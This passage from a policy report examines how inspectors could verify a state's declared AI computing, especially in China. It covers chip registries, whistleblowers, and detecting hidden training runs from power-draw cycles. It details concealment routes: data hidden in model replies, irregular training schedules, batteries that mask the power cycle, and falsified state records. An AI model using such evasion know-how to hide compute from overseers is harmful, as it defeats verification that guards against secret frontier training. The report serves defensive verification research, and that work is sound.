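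Inspectors could use the gateway to confirm that the recorded traffic matched the declared work, but not that the chips did nothing else. Small, unavoidable variations in chatbot replies could also carry hidden data. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Making replies more exactly reproducible would reduce the amount of data they could hide. A state that owned the building might not need to remove the model, since it could run the model on site and send out only brief answers. The gateway also depends on inspectors being sure that the building has no other connection to the outside world.

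### Finding undeclared sites

A hidden cluster is easier to find if it has to be large. A 2 MW site is enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in six months, but 5 × 10^26 FLOP in nine months would take about 53,000 chips and 74 MW.

Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres may work if the agreement covers only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. Satellites can reveal construction and power lines, but analysts may confuse a data centre with another industrial building. A state could also build underground or underwater. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement, but they point out that an unusual building needs specialist contractors, so more people could reveal it.

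Both reports put more weight on tracking chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors could register chips at the factory, then record each sale and move and check random samples until the owners destroyed the chips. Tracking would also help against a state that spread its training over many small sites.

A chip registry must be very accurate to rule out small training runs. If inspectors failed to trace 0.1% of China's reported capacity of about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, those chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over four months. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in nine months would take 2.4% of the total, which inspectors with a good registry would be more likely to notice. But millions of chips are already in use without central tracking, some of them possibly smuggled. A verifier would also need access to chip factories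 in the country it was checking, or that country could make chips that never entered the registry.

People are the other main source of evidence. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Under the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues suggest, employees could read parts of their employer's declaration in confidence and meet the verifier regularly in person. The meetings would follow a narrow list of questions to protect trade secrets. Rewards and anonymity would encourage employees to report any false statements in the declaration. Employees could also reveal a violation by accident if they gave conflicting accounts in interviews. These methods will become weaker if AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know about each project.

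Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites in another state without its permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear agreements, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But governments rarely want to reveal how they got such evidence, so other countries may not believe them. Countries with small intelligence services would have to rely on rivals such as the United States and China to watch each other.

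### How soon the methods could work

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to design and introduce if governments treated the problem as urgently as the United States treated terrorism after 11 September 2001. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year.

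| Method | Technical feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Link limits | High | Under 1 year |
| Chip-hour accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Location checks on chips | High | 2–4 years |
| Secure monitoring device beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

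Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The estimated time for chip-hour accounting looks especially short, since an account of declared jobs is weak until someone can re-run samples of them. Manufacturing the sensors would also be a large task. Baker and colleagues expect that a precise account could need one device for every data-centre AI chip, or millions in total, although one per rack would be enough for a rougher account.

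### The case that state direction helps

State direction reduces the number of parties a verifier has to deal with. In China, a verifier could negotiate with the central government, which can direct both state carriers and private operators. Where companies own nearly all the clusters, a government would need their consent, or a law to compel them, before it could offer foreign inspectors access.

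A verifier in China could also use the hub plans, the 2025 survey and Shanghai's register of data centres to decide where to start. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating chips in fewer buildings makes monitoring easier, whoever owns or uses the chips.

A government with power over operators could order all of them to install the same cameras and networking equipment, keep job logs in one format and let their staff speak to inspectors. If inspectors found something suspicious, the government could shut down the cluster while they investigated. Baker and colleagues suggest temporary pauses as one response to ambiguous findings. Responsibility would also be clearer, because a government that owned and operated a cluster could not easily blame a rogue company for a violation there.

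### The case that state direction hurts

Checking an operator's claims against meter readings and invoices works only if the operator, the power company and the customer have different interests. A state that controls all three can make their records agree, so three matching records are no stronger evidence than one. Baker and colleagues note that security researchers usually assume they can trust at least one of the companies involved. A coordinated government effort could involve the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user in the same deception.

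A state can also reassign chips quickly. It could move the tenants off the 20,000-accelerator site, complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 15 days and then let the tenants return. Inspectors who visited every three months could miss the whole run, so they would need continuous monitoring. The state could also expel the inspectors and start a run before other countries had agreed on a response.

The planning system could also help hide a site. The authorities that keep the public register approve grid connections too, so they could approve power for a cluster and leave it off the register. Maps of the hubs show where the government wants data centres, but a secret military cluster could be anywhere. Whistleblowers would face greater danger because the organisation they accused would also control the police. The state could choose a small, loyal team and keep it under surveillance.

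### Which evidence remains useful

State direction can make it easier for inspectors to get access to sites, but it makes the state's records less valuable as evidence. Access matters most in the near term because, according to Scher and Thiergart, physical inspections can often replace technology that does not exist yet. A government that directs computing could therefore probably prove what happened at its declared sites, if it wanted to, sooner than one that leaves computing to the market. It would have no such advantage in proving that it had no hidden sites, and it would have more ways to conceal one.

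| Technique | Use when the state is the party checked |
|---|---|
| State registers, meter readings and job logs | Only as claims for the verifier to test |
| Chip counts | Valid if inspectors choose the samples and watch the exits |
| Chip-hour accounting | Valid only with independent chip counts and confirmation of the jobs |
| Re-running samples | Valid on a cluster that both sides secure |
| Link limits | Valid while inspectors can watch the cables |
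| Boundary recording | Promising, but untested and dependent on a sealed building |
| Security features in chips | Weak, especially if the state influences the chipmaker |
| Chip-supply records | Stronger for imports than for chips made in the country |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Useful, but open to intimidation |
| Satellites and foreign intelligence | Valid without consent, but incomplete |

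The best near-term combination for declared sites is probably inspectors who count the chips, continuous cameras and link limits, since all three depend mainly on what the verifier can observe directly. Link limits suit sites that only run models, but a site that openly trains them would also need re-running or boundary recording.

### Whether any agreement requires verification

No known international agreement requires a state to prove its AI computing use by any of these methods. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still described such agreements as a future possibility. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI that September. The dialogue does not by itself oblige either government to declare its clusters or admit inspectors, though the two could use it to negotiate such terms. The reporting rules in the EU and California apply to companies and give foreign governments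 no right to verify what the companies report.

Practical trials have been small and cooperative. The UK AI Security Institute worked with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that ran confidential safety tests on chips with built-in data protection. The pilot tested one component with a willing developer, which is much easier than checking a state that may want to deceive. Research funding is also modest. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure monitoring devices for AI chips, about 3% of the cost of renting chips for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP.

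## Using electricity measurements to detect training

A large training run uses a lot of electricity, which an outside party can measure without relying on data from the operator's computers. The available data range from a country's annual totals to a site's monthly bills to readings of a site's supply taken several times a second. Annual totals and monthly bills cannot distinguish training from inference. Rapid readings might, according to several studies from 2026, but nobody has published a test at a large data centre.

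### National totals

China's National Energy Administration put the electricity use of the country's "computing centers" at 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. Global Times, which reported the figure, did not define the term. A Chinese stockbroker gives 193.3 billion for data centres, but labels the same number in its charts as consumption by the information transmission, software and IT services industry. That category also covers telecoms networks and software companies' offices, and it may leave out data centres that banks or factories run for themselves, so the higher figure is probably only a proxy for data-centre consumption.

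The gap between the two figures equals a continuous load of 2.7 GW. By the earlier rule of thumb, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs about 0.2 GW, or 490 GWh in total. The gap is enough electricity for nearly 50 such runs. A single run would use less than 2% of the broker's estimate of growth in 2025, so nobody could find a hidden run by looking for an unexplained rise in the national total.

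Electricity totals for a small area are more useful. A run of this size would increase the planned yearly consumption of the computing park in Qinghai's Hainan prefecture by about half. In Ulanqab, it would make up 12% of the electricity data services used in the first half of 2026, though consumption there was growing fast enough to mask it.

### What a site's bill adds

An electricity bill shows how much energy an address used in a month, which puts an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done. A site that used 3 GWh in a month could not have completed a 10^25 FLOP training run on H100-class chips in that time, because the run needs 6 to 12 GWh. A 10 GWh bill could come from such a run, but it could equally come from 10,000 H100s answering chatbot queries all month.

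The electricity bill is also a weak check on the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide within a plausible energy total. On an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU, they found that an operation took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even 16-bit operations ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A verifier has to accept a total at the top of the range, because an honest operator might have needed that much. An operator whose declared work needed less could use the difference for undeclared work.

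Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. As a share of the chip's capacity, it cannot exceed the smaller of these two quantities:

- energy limit: h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b
- time limit: (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of capacity that declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy that work might need per operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term b allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws apart from its calculations, and g is the speed of hidden arithmetic relative to declared arithmetic.

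Based on the A100 measurements, the most hidden work is possible when h is 0.42. The energy limit is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. In this worst case, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

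This is a theoretical ceiling, but Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% in a real test. The ceiling falls to 66% if the hidden work has to use 16-bit arithmetic, which they consider highly likely for frontier training. Further assumptions reduce it to 5.9%. One is that the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, but no method of checking that is ready for use.

These results come from the energy counters on individual chips, and the formula does not yet cover a whole site. If the 5.9% applied to 20,000 H100s running at their rated speed, an operator could hide almost 4 × 10^25 operations a year, well above the EU's threshold.

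### Why training produces a power cycle

In each step of training, all the chips calculate at the same time, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their corrections, which takes less. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model this as a cycle of about one second, in which calculation takes 55–80% of the time and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Because the chips change phase together, their swings add up to a drop of about 21 MW for 100,000 H100s, counting only the chips.

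Ko and Zhu were studying grid stability. A large load that rises and falls at the wrong frequency can cause power to oscillate across a whole region. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, has raised the same concern. For a verifier, though, a large swing helps because it makes the cycle easier to measure from outside.

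Inference normally has no such shared rhythm. Requests arrive at irregular times, and servers continually add them to batches and remove them, so power varies at many frequencies at once. A monthly bill cannot show the difference. Even a meter that recorded average power every 15 minutes would combine about 900 training cycles into one reading.

### Following the cycle as it drifts

The cycle is harder to find because its length varies. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating processor or a congested network link can change the pace for anything from seconds to hours. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) proposes a detector that follows these changes, using a technique borrowed from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

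1. A meter outside the operator's control records the site's power for five minutes.
2. Software divides the record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It compares each frequency with the typical level in the same frame, so that a slow rise in the total load does not look like a cycle.
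4. It finds the path through the frames that collects the strongest signal, with a penalty for each change of frequency. A real cycle that drifts gradually scores well, while random peaks do not line up.
5. If the best path's score is above a threshold, the software reports training.

In symbols, the score is

V = (1/N) × max [ΣL − λ × Σ|change in frequency|]

where N is the number of frames and L is the logarithm of the ratio in step 3. The penalty λ is one unit for each change of 0.0625 cycles per second.

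All the test data were simulated. The data for training runs came from Ko and Zhu's model, with drift added. Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own and deliberately made it noisy. In the main tests, either a large training run or inference took 90% of the site's peak AI power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute records without the large run would cause a false alarm.

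When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the detector found at least 96% of them, even with the greatest drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs when the cycle was steady, but only 23% at a level of drift where the new detector still found every run.

The method needs only a simple meter that takes two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced detection by a similar amount, because it smooths out a cycle of about that length. Two readings a second add up to 63 million a year, or about 250 megabytes at four bytes each, so storage is not an obstacle.

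### What concealment costs

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight general ways of disguising training, such as making its steps less regular or mixing it with other work. The detector still found at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings they tried. Only very irregular schedules hid many runs, and the most effective of these hid 73% of five-minute records without slowing the chips.

A large run lasts for weeks, however, so a verifier can combine the evidence from many records. For each record, the software estimates p, the probability of a score at least that high if the large training run were not happening. It converts p to 1/(2√p), multiplies the results together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A record with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while an ordinary one with p = 0.5 reduces it by about 30%. In simulations without the large run, this rule raised three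 false alarms in 2,000 site-days. Treating every five-minute alarm separately would produce about three false alarms a day at each site.

The combined test detected 44% of runs on the most effective schedule within an hour and 87% within a day. Longer monitoring would still miss nearly all the rest, because their evidence did not grow over time. Another irregular schedule hid 55% of individual records, but within six hours the combined test detected every run that used it.

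Both schedules make learning less efficient. In tests on a model with only 30 million weights, reaching the same quality took 93% more compute with the schedule that was harder to detect and 267% more with the other. Careful tuning reduced the 93% to 81%. The extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

If a 93% penalty applied at full scale, it would add about $13 million to the $14 million cost of renting chips for 10^25 FLOP. A government that wanted a secret model could easily afford that. At the scale of Grok 4, the penalty would be over $450 million. The developer would also need nearly twice the chips or time. For a country short of chips, that might be harder than finding the money.

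### Measuring closer to the chip

Other studies from 2026 measured real hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads at 10 million readings a second. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Much of the evidence came from a brief dip in power at the end of a training step, when the chip updates the weights. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. The disguise that was hardest to detect escaped detection in up to half of the recordings for some models, until they added a specific check for the dip.

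An operator can also read power, temperature and other values from counters built into the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy on nine GPU models, but accuracy was only 43–87% on the most difficult disguised workloads. The method needs no extra sensors, but an operator who controls the software could send the verifier false readings. It therefore suits a cloud company checking its tenants better than a foreign government checking the cloud company.

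These classifiers need examples of training to learn from. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded a chip doing permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the reference recording, the system could later miss hidden training with no sign that anything was wrong.

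| Study | Where it measures | Test | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Supply to a site | Simulated sites | Found at least 96% of undisguised runs | No test at a real site |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | 1,610 recordings | 97% accuracy on undisguised work | Needs access to the servers |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside chips | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | Operator could falsify the data |
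| Kimpson | Power cable of one chip | 23.4 hours of recordings | Flagged at least 99.9% of training windows | Depends on honest reference recordings |

A meter on the electricity supply can cover an entire hall. Measurements at the chip have better experimental support, but covering a whole site with them could require a probe for every accelerator, and installers would have to open the servers.

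### What an alarm cannot establish

The detection rates for whole sites are only as reliable as the simulations. Ko and Zhu based their model on published measurements, but the inference model has not been comparably checked against real traffic. A single A100 is a poor substitute for a site, because it has no other chips to wait for and its power varies by only about 0.4% over a training step. A verifier would also have to set the threshold with records from the site itself, and make sure nobody was secretly training while it collected them.

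The detector may miss some ordinary large training runs because it looks for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3 seconds. In the earlier example of linked clusters, a site with 10,000 H100s needed 15 seconds for each step of a trillion-weight model. A verifier could use longer frames to look for slower cycles, but the published results do not show how well that would work.

Very large sites present a similar problem. The simulated main run always used at least 20% of the site's AI power, but a run on 10,000 H100s would use less than 1% at a site the size of Colossus 2.

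Any load with a regular cycle can cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that did not produce a trained model, including periodic inference requests, a repeated non-AI calculation and a chip's own power controller. Three classifiers based on the same kind of power data labelled each load as training in at least 97% of records. Real sites may have similar loads, for example if a company runs a large batch of test questions through a model. The verifier could keep a list of harmless cycles at each site, but an operator who knew the list could try to make training resemble one of them.

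An alarm is most informative at a site where the operator has declared no training. If the rules allow small training jobs, the verifier must also estimate the detected run's size, and energy use gives only a rough estimate.

The power cycle also cannot show which developer is training when several rent from one operator, as in Qingyang. The operator's job logs and contracts could, so an alarm is useful in practice because it gives an investigator a specific site and specific hours to ask about.

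### Private lines, load shifting and storage

China's power policies create gaps in what the public grid's meters record. Global Times reports that Huadian's dedicated line from wind and solar farms in Inner Mongolia bypasses the public grid. A verifier who relied on the grid company's meters could therefore miss an average load of about 80 MW. If the cluster also has a grid connection, those meters might still record part of the training cycle, depending on how the two supplies are connected. At the Lianghekou hydropower station, 2,000 Chinese AI chips operate inside the plant, so their electricity may never pass through a public meter.

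Load shifting mainly disrupts comparisons of energy totals. A site that switches to diesel generators, as some did in the Shanghai trial that Li describes, can look almost idle on its grid bill while its chips run at full power. A job that moves between regions splits its energy use across the sites' bills. But these changes happen over minutes or hours, so a meter close to the chips could still detect a cycle of about one second.

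Batteries are a more serious problem, because one that charged and discharged during every training step could hide the cycle from a meter on the grid side. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, but they point out that the method would not slow the training, although the operator would have to pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy it wasted.

An operator may also smooth its load for the legitimate purpose of protecting the grid. If regulators required every large data centre to do this, the signal could disappear from grid connections even if no one was trying to hide a training run.

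Huadian's project already includes batteries that can supply 64.8 MW for four hours, a duration suited to storing wind and solar energy. There is no public evidence that they respond from second to second, but their rated power is well above the swing of about 24 MW that training would cause at an 80 MW site.

The Chinese state owns State Grid, whose Shanghai subsidiary led the load-shifting trial. This ownership would help the government monitor Chinese companies, since it could order rapid meters at every large site and compare any alarms with the operators' job logs. But a foreign verifier would have to treat State Grid's readings, like the state's other records, as claims to test.

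### Where a verifier's own meter would have to sit

The verifier needs to own the meter, seal it against tampering and install it between the accelerators and any battery. The meter can stay outside the racks if a battery serves a whole building or row of racks, but it has to go inside if the batteries are there, which is closer to the chips than Kimpson and colleagues assumed. They also suggest a second meter on the battery. To flatten the load, the battery would have to charge and discharge in time with the training steps, so measuring its power would reveal the cycle.

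Inspectors would also have to trace every cable that enters the hall, including dedicated lines and connections to backup generators. They could meter each supply and add the readings, or use one meter after the point where the supplies join.

Separate meters for each hall would make small runs easier to find at large sites. Suppose the 20,000-accelerator site from the previous section had ten halls of 2,000 accelerators each. A run of 10^25 FLOP confined to one hall would take almost five months and use nearly all of that hall's power. A faster run would have to spread across several halls, and the verifier could look for the same cycle on more than one meter.
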